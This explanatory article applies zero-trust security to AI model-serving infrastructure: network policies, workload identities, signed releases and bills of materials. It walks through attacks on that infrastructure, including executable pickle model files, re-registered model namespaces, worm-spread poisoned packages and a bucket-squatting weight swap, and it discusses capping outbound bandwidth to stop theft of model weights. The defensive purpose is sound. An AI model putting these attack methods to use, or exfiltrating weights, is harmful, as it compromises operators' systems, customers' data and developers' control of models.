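# Zero-trust architecture for AI serving infrastructure: access control, signed releases and software bills of materials

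## What an AI serving stack is and what zero trust asks of it

An AI serving stack is all the software that handles a request to an AI model and returns the model's answer. It includes the gateway that receives the request, the inference server that runs the model, the storage that holds the model's files, and the cluster of machines underneath. Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which every connection and every piece of software must pass a check before it is trusted, even if it is on the right network or has the right name. The approach was developed around office networks, well before large language models, so it has to be adapted somewhat for a serving stack.

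The stack holds things an attacker might want: customers' prompts, the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the gateway's keys to outside model providers, and expensive accelerators.

### An example stack

Consider a company that serves an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The weights take up 140 GB, the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. Kliukovkin (2026) used the same figure to represent a large model in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*.

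The company runs everything on Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes programs over a cluster of machines. Each program is packaged with the libraries and files it needs in a container image, and a container is a running copy of an image. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network address and can share disk space. It adds pods when load rises and starts replacements elsewhere when a machine fails. Network addresses therefore change constantly, so they don't reliably identify programs.

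One pod runs the gateway, an open-source program such as LiteLLM. Several others run an inference server such as vLLM. The company's engineers installed both from public Python packages when they built the images. The weights are stored separately from the images in a bucket, a named space in a cloud provider's storage service, because they are very large, change on a different schedule from the code and usually come from a different team.

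### The path of a request

1. A customer's application opens an encrypted connection to the gateway and sends a prompt together with an API key, a secret string that stands for the customer's account.
2. The gateway looks up the key, chooses a model, and forwards the prompt to an inference server, which it finds by a service name inside the cluster.
3. The inference server runs the prompt through the weights and generates an answer.
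4. The answer goes back through the gateway to the customer.

In the traditional arrangement, the only real check is at the gateway. The inference server accepts any prompt that reaches its port (the numbered address where a program receives network traffic), on the assumption that only the company's own programs can reach it. This is trust by location. The gateway sends the customer's prompt to whatever program answers under the service name, which is trust by name. Both assumptions fail once an attacker gets code running in any other pod of the cluster. The API key also gives weaker protection than it appears to, because anyone with a copy can pass as the customer.

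### The path of a release

Code and weights arrive by separate routes. The gateway's code starts in a public source repository. A build system turns it into a package and publishes it to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. When the company's engineers build their image, an installer downloads the package by name and version, then its dependencies and their dependencies. The engineers push the image to a container registry, and Kubernetes pulls it from there to start a pod.

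A training run produces the weights. The developer uploads them to a model hub, a public site for sharing models, and the company copies them into its bucket. The next step depends on the serving platform. In KServe, which is widely used on Kubernetes, the company's configuration specifies the model's address. When the pod starts, a helper container called the storage initializer downloads the files from that address to a disk volume it shares with the inference server, then exits. The server then loads the weights into accelerator memory.

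Almost every handover here relies on a name, which may be a package name and version, a revision on the hub, a path in the bucket or an image tag such as "latest". Whoever controls the location a name points to can often replace what is there. For weights, Kliukovkin found that the usual download follows a changeable reference, doesn't check the result against anything, and happens after the cluster has made all its decisions about whether to admit the pod. If someone takes over the bucket, re-points the hub revision or tampers with the connection, the pod still starts normally and serves unverified weights.

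Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, attribute this exposure to the lack of any authenticity check in existing machine-learning systems. That claim is now slightly too broad, since NVIDIA, for example, signs the models in its catalog. Kliukovkin notes, however, that checking such signatures on the serving side is still manual. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it before every later use, including when uploading it to a hub and when selecting a model to deploy.

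### Digests, signatures and certificates

Instead of trusting a file's name, a company can check its bytes using a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The common method SHA-256 reduces a file of any length, even 140 GB of weights, to 64 hexadecimal characters, and changing a single byte of the file changes the digest. If the company's configuration specifies an image by digest instead of by tag, Kubernetes either gets exactly that image or fails to start it. The expected digest must come from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who controls a web page with both the file and its digest can replace both.

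A public-key signature closes that gap. The signer keeps a private key secret and hands out a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the file's digest and the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact digest. Someone who controls the bucket can swap the weights but cannot produce a matching signature without the private key.

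*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and other national agencies, points out that checksums, hashes and signatures verify a file's integrity against its source but don't reveal changes made before publication. A file that passes these checks can therefore still be unsafe. If the developer's own machine inserted a backdoor before signing, the signature will still be valid.

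A certificate is a signed statement, usually with an expiry date, that ties a public key to a name. A certificate authority issues it, and other parties trust it because they trust the authority. Web browsers check which site they have reached using certificates in TLS, the protocol that also encrypts the connection. In mutual TLS, both ends present a certificate, so the inference server in the example can tell the gateway from every other pod even when their addresses change.

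### What zero trust requires

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, is the standard account of zero trust. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Least privilege means granting only the access that the task needs. A zero trust architecture is an organization's plan for applying zero trust ideas.

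A policy decision point and a policy enforcement point handle every access. Within the decision point, a policy engine decides whether to grant access based on the rules and outside information, such as whether the requesting machine has known vulnerabilities. A policy administrator then carries out the decision by issuing a credential for the session and sending instructions to the enforcement point, which sits in the path of the traffic and opens, monitors and closes the connection.

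Rose and colleagues call the area behind an enforcement point an implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted. An enforcement point can't apply policy to anything that happens behind it, so it should be moved closer to the resource it protects. With the gateway as the only enforcement point, the example stack's implicit trust zone is the whole cluster. Putting an enforcement point in front of each inference server shrinks the zone to one pod.

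The publication sets out seven tenets. The left column below paraphrases them; the right applies each to the example.

| Tenet | In the example stack |
|---|---|
| 1. All data sources and computing services count as resources | The bucket, the gateway and each inference server need their own access rules |
| 2. The organization secures all communication, wherever it takes place | The hop from gateway to inference server gets the same protection as the hop from the internet |
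| 3. Access covers one session and one resource, with least privilege | An inference pod may read this model's files, but may not alter them or open other buckets |
| 4. A dynamic policy takes account of identity, software, device state and behavior | A valid credential fails if it comes from a pod running an unapproved image |
| 5. The organization monitors the integrity of its assets and trusts none of them inherently | Engineers know which packages and which weights each pod has loaded |
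| 6. Authentication and authorization precede access, and trust comes up for review throughout | Credentials expire quickly, and a pod that fails a later check loses its connection |
| 7. The organization collects information about its assets and traffic and improves its policy with it | Records of refusals and downloads lead to better rules |

Rose and colleagues present these as an ideal that few organizations will reach in full, and they expect most to combine zero trust with older perimeter defenses. They exclude anonymous public users because a company cannot impose its internal policies on strangers, though it can apply some of them to registered customers, such as the callers in the example.

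The definition of zero trust calls for access decisions per request, while the third tenet grants access per session and allows the evaluation to have happened only "sometime recently". The difference is large for a connection that carries thousands of prompts. The tenets also mostly concern who may access what. They cover the release path chiefly through the fifth tenet, on monitoring assets, which gives little basis for deciding whether to load a new set of weights.

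### From office networks to production code

The Jericho Forum publicized the idea of "de-perimeterization" in 2004, arguing against trust based on network location and reliance on single, static defenses around a large network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term zero trust. Google put the idea into practice for its employees under the name BeyondCorp. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, explained that an attacker who breaches a company's perimeter has fairly easy access to the privileged network inside, so Google was removing the need for such a network and moving its internal applications to the internet. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, in *BeyondCorp*, described the replacement, in which access depends on the user and the state of the device, and the office network is trusted no more than any other.

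BeyondProd extends zero trust from people to services and code. Google described it in a 2019 white paper, according to Google's *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd*. It is the closest precedent for a serving stack because it joins the request path to the release path. In Google's example, a frontend service authenticates the user, obtains a short-lived ticket in the user's name and passes it to a storage service with its call. The storage service checks that the frontend has a valid certificate, that this frontend may call it, that the ticket is genuine and that the user may see the data. It refuses the request if any check fails.

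Only a machine that has passed a verified startup can receive identities for the services it hosts. For the code, a second engineer reviews each change, a central build system produces the package with a signed record of how it was built, and a check at deployment verifies that record. A valid certificate therefore carries information about the code as well as the caller. Google still keeps a network perimeter, where a shared front end absorbs denial-of-service attacks.

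Zero trust requires more than encryption. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering traffic, but a program that shouldn't have access can still open an encrypted connection, and an encrypted download can still contain poisoned weights. A virtual private network (VPN) also falls short, because it usually checks users once and then lets them inside the perimeter without checking them again.

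Despite its name, zero trust still requires trusting someone. It bases trust on named identities and explicit checks instead of network location, and people still have to run the systems behind them. The company in the example must trust the certificate authority, the people who write its policies and whoever holds the signing keys. If an attacker takes control of any of these, the checks still pass, as they did in October 2026 when the LiteLLM gateway's own release pipeline signed a malicious version.

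### Official guidance for AI systems

Recent government guidance applies these ideas to AI piecemeal. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) covers access control for agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through tools. Australia's cyber security centre wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. It advises organizations to align their controls with NIST's zero trust architecture. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and use mutual TLS for every call to another agent or a service. Operators should refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry, and a central policy decision point should approve or deny each action. The agencies warn against checking permissions only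 at startup, because an attacker can exploit a permission that is no longer valid.

For the release path, multinational guidance that NCSC-NZ co-issued in March 2026 tells organizations to treat everything from the web as untrusted, verify models by hash or signature, and keep a registry of approved model versions. It also calls for a software bill of materials (a machine-readable list of components) and an equivalent for AI. NSA's earlier information sheet, *AI Data Security* (May 2025), covers signatures, provenance and trusted infrastructure for data. It recommends applying zero trust principles to data security and using quantum-resistant cryptography for authentication, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

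NIST has not finished its AI-specific controls. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the agency's general catalog of security controls to AI, including model weights and configuration settings. The project had "Securing AI Systems" in its title until October 2026, when an executive order required different terminology. It has so far produced a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. A company that runs a language model today has to assemble its requirements from the general architecture and this partial guidance.

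### The attackers

What a check is worth depends on the attacker. Kliukovkin, in a design for verifying weights as they download, treats the storage and the network as hostile but trusts the cluster's control software, the machine and every container in the pod. Six kinds of attacker matter for the example stack:

- An outsider who can reach a port has no credentials, only a network route to the gateway or, through a configuration mistake, straight to an inference server.
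- A malicious publisher uploads a harmful package or model under an account of their own, perhaps with a name close to a popular one, and waits for the company to choose it.
- Whoever controls the storage can replace files in the bucket, the hub or a registry without touching the systems that produced them.
- Whoever holds a maintainer's credentials can publish under the genuine name. A stolen publishing token opened the way to the first LiteLLM compromise, in March 2026.
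- An insider at the company can change the configuration itself. Kliukovkin's design leaves this attacker aside, since a person who can rewrite the specification can also rewrite which weights it calls for.
- The host operator, usually a cloud provider, controls the physical machines and may be able to read prompts and weights from memory while the model runs, even if every access rule and signature is in order.

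## Attacks that arrive through models and packages

A malicious publisher, someone who controls the storage and someone who holds a maintainer's credentials all reach the serving stack through something the company downloads. They differ in what they change, and so in which checks can stop them. Sorting by what the attacker changes gives four kinds of attack:

- Executable model file: the attacker puts code into a model's files, and the code runs when a server loads the model.
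- Re-pointed name: the attacker makes a trusted name lead to something else.
- Poisoned package: the attacker publishes a harmful version of a software package that the stack installs.
- Swapped weights: the attacker replaces the model's files in storage or on the way to the server.

One attack can combine several of these.

### Executable model files

Many Python programs save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. One of the instructions calls a Python function with arguments from the file, because Python can rebuild some objects only that way. Whoever writes the file can choose a function that runs a system command. *Pickle in the Middle*, by the Unit 42 team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that the code runs as soon as a program calls the loading function. Checking the model's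 type or shape after loading is therefore too late to stop the code from running.

Hugging Face, which runs the largest model hub, developed the safetensors format to avoid this. A safetensors file opens with a short header that lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each array of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no hooks for running code on loading, as the blog Hive Security points out, so only a bug in the loader could turn such a file into an attack. PyTorch, the most common machine-learning library, can load older files in a restricted mode that permits only a short list of functions. PyTorch made this mode the default in early 2025 and soon afterwards disclosed a flaw that had let crafted files bypass it in earlier versions.

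Safetensors protects only the weights file. A model's repository can also hold Python files, which developers use to define a new architecture before the common libraries support it. Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM both have an option, trust_remote_code, that downloads and runs these files. The option is off by default, but a company serving a model on its release day may have to turn it on. The repository's publisher can then run any code on the inference server, whatever format the weights are in.

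Malicious models have turned up on public hubs for years, though it is unclear how many harmed anyone. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face containing harmful code, most of them PyTorch files. One opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that gives a remote user a command line on it. JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded that one, and it is hard to tell a researcher's experiment from a criminal's tool by looking at the file.

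In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, found two more models with reverse shells that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report. That May, ReversingLabs found three PyPI packages disguised as a development kit from Alibaba's AI lab, with data-stealing code hidden in a bundled PyTorch model file. The packages were available for less than a day and were downloaded about 1,600 times.

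By April 2025, Protect AI, a firm that scans the model hub for Hugging Face, had examined 4.47 million model versions and found about 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models. That total is not a count of attacks, because it includes files that only use an unusual function.

Hub scanners mostly search pickle files for calls that a model shouldn't need, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. They catch ordinary cases with little effort, but they can miss a dangerous function that nobody has listed yet, or a malformed file that the scanner and the loader handle differently, as in the February 2025 case. Hugging Face warns about flagged files but still lets people download them. These scans also can't detect whether the weights in a clean safetensors file make the model misbehave. For the example company, it is simpler to refuse pickle files and repository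 code by default and review each exception by hand.

### Re-pointed names

A model's identifier on Hugging Face combines the publishing account's name and the model's name, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. Once an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name again. To test how an attacker could exploit this, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, searched the catalogs of two cloud platforms for models whose author accounts no longer existed. They registered some of those account names and uploaded replacement models that had the old names and contained a reverse shell.

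Google's Vertex AI deployed the researchers' model in place of the original, which gave them access to the container hosting it. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave them the permissions of the model's endpoint, and through those, initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim, some of them in default settings and example notebooks. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, offered several vulnerable models taken from Hugging Face, so a company can receive a re-pointed model without contacting Hugging Face itself.

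When an account is deleted, downloads of its models fail until somebody takes the name, which gives users some warning. An attacker can replace a transferred model without that warning. If one firm buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the firm later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops working and the old name leads to the attacker's model, while users' code keeps running without interruption.

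Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts have disappeared and blocks those models from deployment on Vertex AI. The scans protect only Vertex AI and can leave a gap of several hours after an account disappears.

The files behind a model's name can also change while the account keeps the same owner. Each model repository uses Git, a version-control system that gives every saved state of the files, or commit, an identifier computed from its contents. The usual loading call doesn't specify a commit and fetches the latest version, so whoever takes over the publisher's account controls the next download. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, which means specifying an exact commit in the call.

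Pinning should also stop the namespace takeover, since the attacker's new repository won't contain the old commit and the download will fail. But someone has to check the commit before pinning it, because the pinned version could itself be bad, and update the pin when the publisher corrects a fault.

For production systems, Saraf and Balassiano also advise copying the model to company-controlled storage after it has been scanned and verified. The example company already keeps its weights in its own bucket, so a re-pointed name can hurt it only when an engineer makes the copy or an automatic job refreshes it by name.

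### Poisoned packages

A software package contains code that the user means to run, so an attacker does not need to abuse a file format to execute harmful code. That code can run during installation or when a program imports the package.

Between December 25 and 30, 2022, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test builds on Linux could receive a malicious package named torchtriton. PyTorch kept a genuine dependency of that name on its own package index, but an attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and the installer gave the PyPI copy priority. The malicious code took system details, environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys), login keys for other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

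In December 2024 attackers got into the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, through a specially crafted pull request (a proposal to change a project's code). The first malicious version was on PyPI for about twelve hours and the second for about one. Both used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. Days later the attackers used a PyPI token to publish two more malicious versions.

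The more recent attacks spread from one package to the next, as the Shai-Hulud worm did in September 2025. According to Akamai, a cloud and security company, the worm stole a publishing token for npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, then listed every package the token could reach and injected malicious code into them.

On May 11, 2026, a new variant of the Shai-Hulud worm compromised more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, with 404 malicious versions in total, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages*. It entered through TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) links the wave to a hacking group known as TeamPCP and reports TanStack's findings. The attackers ran code inside the project's automated build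 on GitHub, read a short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory, and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages without stealing an npm token. Because the project's real workflow had published them, the packages carried valid build provenance, a signed record of how an artifact was built.

The worm also reached mistralai, the Python package that programs use to call models from the French developer Mistral AI. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that the investigation found an affected developer device but no impact on the company's global infrastructure. The malicious PyPI version, 2.4.6, was online for about three hours on May 12. On Linux, importing the package ran the malicious code, which downloaded a second program disguised with the name of the Transformers library. That program ran in the background and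 collected credentials from the places where developers usually keep them. The company's npm packages also had malicious versions, but these did nothing because a file they needed was missing.

GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) records that the fake release bypassed the project's normal release pipeline and that the repository had no tag, commit or release run for that version. A rule that accepted only packages from that pipeline would have blocked it, but the equivalent rule for TanStack would have let the malicious packages through. LiteLLM's gateway was an obvious target for the fake mistralai release, but it was unaffected because LiteLLM calls Mistral's service directly over the web and never imports the package.

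The October 2026 attack on Tensorlake went further and compromised the project's source code. Tensorlake is a cloud platform that gives developers isolated environments for running AI agents and the code they write. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that someone pushed malicious files to the main branch of Tensorlake's repository under a maintainer's name on October 7. About a day later, the repository's own release workflow published them to npm as version 0.5.144 of the development kit. Antipov's Russian-language account, *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (2026), adds that the release had valid provenance. The provenance correctly identified where the package came from, but the source code was already malicious.

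Security researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication, and npm had removed it by the time The Hacker News reported the attack on October 8. The package normally gets about 12,000 downloads a week. Tensorlake's packages for Python and Rust showed no sign of infection.

The malware ran during installation and looked for much of what a serving team keeps on its machines: credentials for npm, GitHub, Amazon's cloud, Kubernetes and Vault (a store for secrets), as well as login keys and configuration files for AI coding tools. It also made it dangerous to revoke a stolen GitHub token, which is the normal response. A background program checked every 60 seconds whether the token still worked and could delete the user's home directory if the owner had revoked it. Victims therefore had to isolate the machine and remove that program before revoking the token.

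Tensorlake's isolation did not help here. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an article by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the platform isolates agents and the code they generate, while the development kit runs on developers' computers, application servers and build machines. The example company has the same gap if it locks down its inference pods but lets the build machine that makes their images hold cloud keys and install the newest version of any package.

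### Swapped weights

In these attacks, the attacker replaces the contents of a model or package and leaves names and accounts unchanged. *Pickle in the Middle* describes the best-documented demonstration, on Google's Vertex AI. When a customer uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, Google's development kit derived a bucket name from the customer's project ID and region. If a bucket with that name existed, the kit used it without checking who owned it. Unit 42 could therefore create the bucket first, in its own project, and wait for the customer's upload.

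The customer's kit then uploaded the model to the researchers' bucket. The upload triggered a function in the researchers' project after 0.8 seconds, and the function had replaced the model by 1.4 seconds. A Google service read the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload to prepare it for deployment. The substitute was a pickle-based file, so it ran code when the serving container loaded it. That code sent out the container's access token, which let the researchers read model files from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including a complete set of trained weights.

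The attack needed no credentials and no action by the victim beyond a normal upload, but it worked only if the customer relied on the default bucket and that bucket did not already exist. Google fixed the flaw in March and April 2026, first by adding a random part to the bucket name and then by checking ownership. Comparing digests would also have exposed the swap, provided that the customer computed the digest before the upload and the serving side checked the file against it. Even the file's size changed, from 601 bytes to 2,945.

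In the example stack, the attacker can make the same swap without rushing, because the file stays in the bucket until the next pod starts. Swapping weights in transit is harder. The attacker needs a position on the network between the bucket and the pod, and TLS blocks most attempts from there unless the attacker also has a certificate that the pod accepts.

### Real incidents and demonstrations

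Security people often argue that real attackers go after packages and developers' credentials, and that manipulated weights are mainly a research result. The public record mostly supports this. The package attacks above put working malware on real registries, in several cases through the accounts or pipelines of known projects. The malicious models on Hugging Face were also real uploads, but there is far less evidence that they did harm. Researchers carried out the namespace takeovers on Vertex AI and Azure themselves, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no exploitation of the Vertex AI upload flaw in the wild.

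Attackers have also targeted serving software directly. In April 2026, three consecutive PyPI releases of Xinference, a platform for running models, contained malicious code. OX Security traced it to a commit by the project's automated account, which an attacker had allegedly taken over. The LiteLLM gateway was first compromised in March, and credentials stolen in that attack may have enabled one on Telnyx, an AI voice service. On March 27, malicious versions of Telnyx's development kit appeared on PyPI with no matching release on GitHub. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who thought LiteLLM was the most likely route, since the malware there had collected environment variables from the machines it reached.

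Attackers have practical reasons to prefer poisoned packages to altered weights. A poisoned package runs on every machine that installs it, and each stolen publishing token can let the attacker poison more packages. Altering weights takes more work for a less certain reward, because the attacker has to change the model's behavior without spoiling its ordinary answers, then wait for someone to use the model in a way that triggers the change. Even the demonstrations with models on Vertex AI and Azure used the models to carry ordinary code and did not change their answers. Separate research covers backdoors learned in training, which do change a model's answers.

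Still, the count of reported cases is probably skewed. Firms watch the package registries closely enough to catch a bad release in minutes, and package malware leaves files and network traffic behind, while a safetensors file with altered numbers leaves neither. If the example company never compares its weights with a known digest, it is unlikely to notice a swap, so it won't report one. The lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence about weights than it would be about packages.

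The two risks are also linked by credentials. The Tensorlake malware searched for cloud and Kubernetes credentials, which at many companies are enough to write to the bucket that stores the model weights. A thief who has them may prefer to steal data or mine cryptocurrency, but could also replace the model with a single upload.

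## Deny-by-default access between the parts of the stack

If a poisoned package or model file runs code in one pod, the damage depends largely on what that pod can connect to. Under deny by default, the pod can make only the connections that a rule explicitly allows. If the policy instead allows every connection that no rule forbids, an attacker can use any route nobody thought to block.

Deny-by-default access differs from three older protections that resemble it. Authentication establishes who is calling, but a server can authenticate every caller and still let all of them do anything. Encryption protects the contents of a connection, regardless of who opened it. Segmentation by address puts firewalls between zones of IP addresses, but programs within a zone can usually still reach each other, and addresses in a Kubernetes cluster keep changing.

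### Network rules in Kubernetes

According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod accepts traffic from any source until a policy selects it. In the example stack, a forgotten test pod can therefore send prompts straight to the inference server, with no API key and no record at the gateway.

A network policy selects pods by their labels (short tags that engineers attach to them) and lists the connections those pods may accept or open. Once a policy selects a pod for one direction of traffic, the cluster blocks everything in that direction that no policy allows. Policies can only add permissions, so a pod covered by two policies has the permissions of both. Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes* adds that when the sender and receiver both have policies, the sender's must allow the connection out and the receiver's must allow it in. Replies then pass automatically.

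The example company needs few connections:

| From | To | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Gateway | Allow, on its encrypted port |
| Internet | Inference server | Deny |
| Gateway | Inference server | Allow, on the port that takes prompts |
| Gateway | Outside model providers | Allow, for named providers |
| Inference pod | Weights bucket | Allow, for reading |
| Inference pod | Rest of the internet | Deny |
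| Inference pod | Gateway and other inference pods | Deny |
| Any other pod | Inference server | Deny |
| Every pod | The cluster's name service | Allow |

Only the five "allow" rows need rules of their own, because one default covers the rest. The configuration below sets that default and makes one exception, for the gateway:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
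  name: deny-all
  namespace: serving
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: gateway-may-send-prompts
  namespace: serving
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: inference}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8000}
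```

The empty selector in the first policy matches every pod in the "serving" namespace, a named division of the cluster. Because the policy lists no rules, those pods can neither accept nor open connections. The second policy lets pods labeled "inference" accept connections on port 8000 from pods labeled "gateway". The gateway pods still need a matching outbound rule. Every pod also needs an outbound rule for the name service, which is easy to forget, and without it pods cannot look up services by name.

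Kubernetes network policies have supported outbound rules since version 1.8 (Kubernetes, 2017). These rules can specify ranges of IP addresses but not domain names. To allow connections to one model provider and nothing else, the company needs a network plugin that can filter by domain name, or a proxy that checks the destination of every outgoing connection.

Policies also apply to whole pods. The storage initializer and the inference server share a pod, so the server can still reach the bucket after the download ends. The bucket's own permissions have to make that access read-only.

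Labels are also a weak form of identity. Anyone allowed to create pods in the namespace can label one "gateway", and the policy will then allow its traffic.

### Identities for programs

A workload identity ties a connection to a specific program by cryptography. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is the software that most directly implements it. In the example stack it would work like this:

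1. An administrator registers each program with the SPIRE server. One entry might say that a program in the serving namespace, running under the inference server's account and from an approved image, gets the name spiffe://example.com/inference.
2. A SPIRE agent starts on each machine and proves to the server which machine it is on. The evidence can be an instance ID from the cloud provider or a signature from the machine's security chip, according to Palo Alto Networks.
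3. The inference server starts without any password or key and asks the local agent for an identity. The agent finds out from the operating system and Kubernetes which process is asking, and checks its namespace, account and image.
4. If these facts match an entry, the program receives a short-lived certificate with its name, the matching private key, and a trust bundle, which is the set of authority certificates it needs for checking others.
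5. When the gateway connects over mutual TLS, each program proves that it holds its private key and checks the other's certificate against the trust bundle.
6. The inference server compares the gateway's name with a list of permitted callers and refuses any name that isn't on it.

The last step denies access by default by checking each caller's name against a list of permitted programs. SPIFFE supplies trustworthy names, but the company still has to write the list. Without that list, every program with a valid certificate could connect. The inference server needs no changes if a small proxy in its pod handles the certificates and checks the list.

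Because the program starts without a password, there is no long-lived secret in an image or configuration file for malware to collect. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* notes that an attacker with a stolen key can impersonate the program. The certificates expire quickly to limit how long that can last. The default lifetime is one hour, according to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, and the agent replaces certificates automatically.

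SPIFFE also allows signed tokens, which last five minutes by default, in place of certificates. An attacker who intercepts a token can replay it, so SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible. Tokens remain useful when a load balancer between two programs ends the encrypted connection and starts a new one.

Short certificate lifetimes don't help against an attacker who stays inside the pod. Malicious code in the gateway runs as the gateway, so the agent keeps renewing its certificate. If the registration requires an approved image, a pod running a different image can't get a certificate, but a pod running an approved image that contains a poisoned package still can.

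### Outbound traffic

Companies tend to restrict incoming traffic first, but most of the attacks in the previous section also needed outgoing connections. The fake mistralai package downloaded a second program, Unit 42's substitute model on Vertex AI sent an access token to the researchers, and a reverse shell is itself an outgoing connection. If an inference pod can reach only the bucket and the name service, the malicious code still runs, but it can't easily download more tools, receive commands or send data out.

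Even when most outbound connections are blocked, malware can still delete files, waste the accelerators or give wrong answers to customers. It can also send data out through the connections that remain open. Many cloud storage services use the same addresses for all their customers, so a rule that allows the company's bucket by address may also allow an attacker's bucket. Some clouds let the company prevent this by restricting a private storage connection to specified buckets. Malware can also encode small amounts of data in the names it looks up, so the cluster's name service should refuse to look up outside names for pods that don't need them.

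The gateway is harder to confine than the inference server because it holds valuable keys and often has to reach outside providers. Limiting its outbound connections to a list of permitted providers would still stop a malicious package from sending stolen credentials to an address that isn't on the list.

### Capping bandwidth to protect weights

Weights are unusually large for secrets, so a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast data may leave. The example model's weights take up 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits, and dividing that by the permitted rate in bits per second gives the shortest time in which a thief could copy them. A thief may first compress the weights from 16 bits each to 4, which loses some quality but cuts the file to 35 GB. Such compression is routine. *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS's survey of publicly reachable model servers, found that 4-bit formats made up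 72% of the compression formats observed.

| Outbound cap | Time for 140 GB | Time for 35 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 1.9 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3.1 hours | 47 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 31 hours | 7.8 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 3.2 days |

The lowest workable cap depends on the legitimate traffic. Suppose the servers together generate 2,500 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each. The text alone needs 0.08 Mbit/s. But if the servers send each token in a separate message with 250 bytes of formatting, they need about 5 Mbit/s, which is enough to carry 140 GB in 2.6 days. Sending tokens in groups would let the company set a much lower cap.

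The bandwidth cap has to cover all the servers together. If ten servers were each capped at 1 Mbit/s, an attacker who controlled all of them would have 10 Mbit/s. The cap also has to be enforced outside the machines it limits, or the same attacker could switch it off.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* takes the idea furthest by proposing a limit on the total data that inference servers may upload, set so low that an attacker who fully controlled them still couldn't get the weights out. Whether this can work depends on how the model's size compares with the total data its servers must send to customers over its lifetime. Even if the limit is too high to prevent theft, a thief would need a large share of the outgoing bandwidth, which is itself an obstacle, according to the essay.

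Anthropic introduced a less ambitious version in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary" controls on the bandwidth leaving the environments that hold weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the bandwidth limits over time until a thief would have great difficulty stealing the weights before being detected, even after compromising a large part of its systems. The announcement doesn't give the limits, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Claude.

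The controls were among more than 100 that Anthropic aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. To set limits, the company had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It still listed egress controls and protection against more sophisticated insiders as areas to improve.

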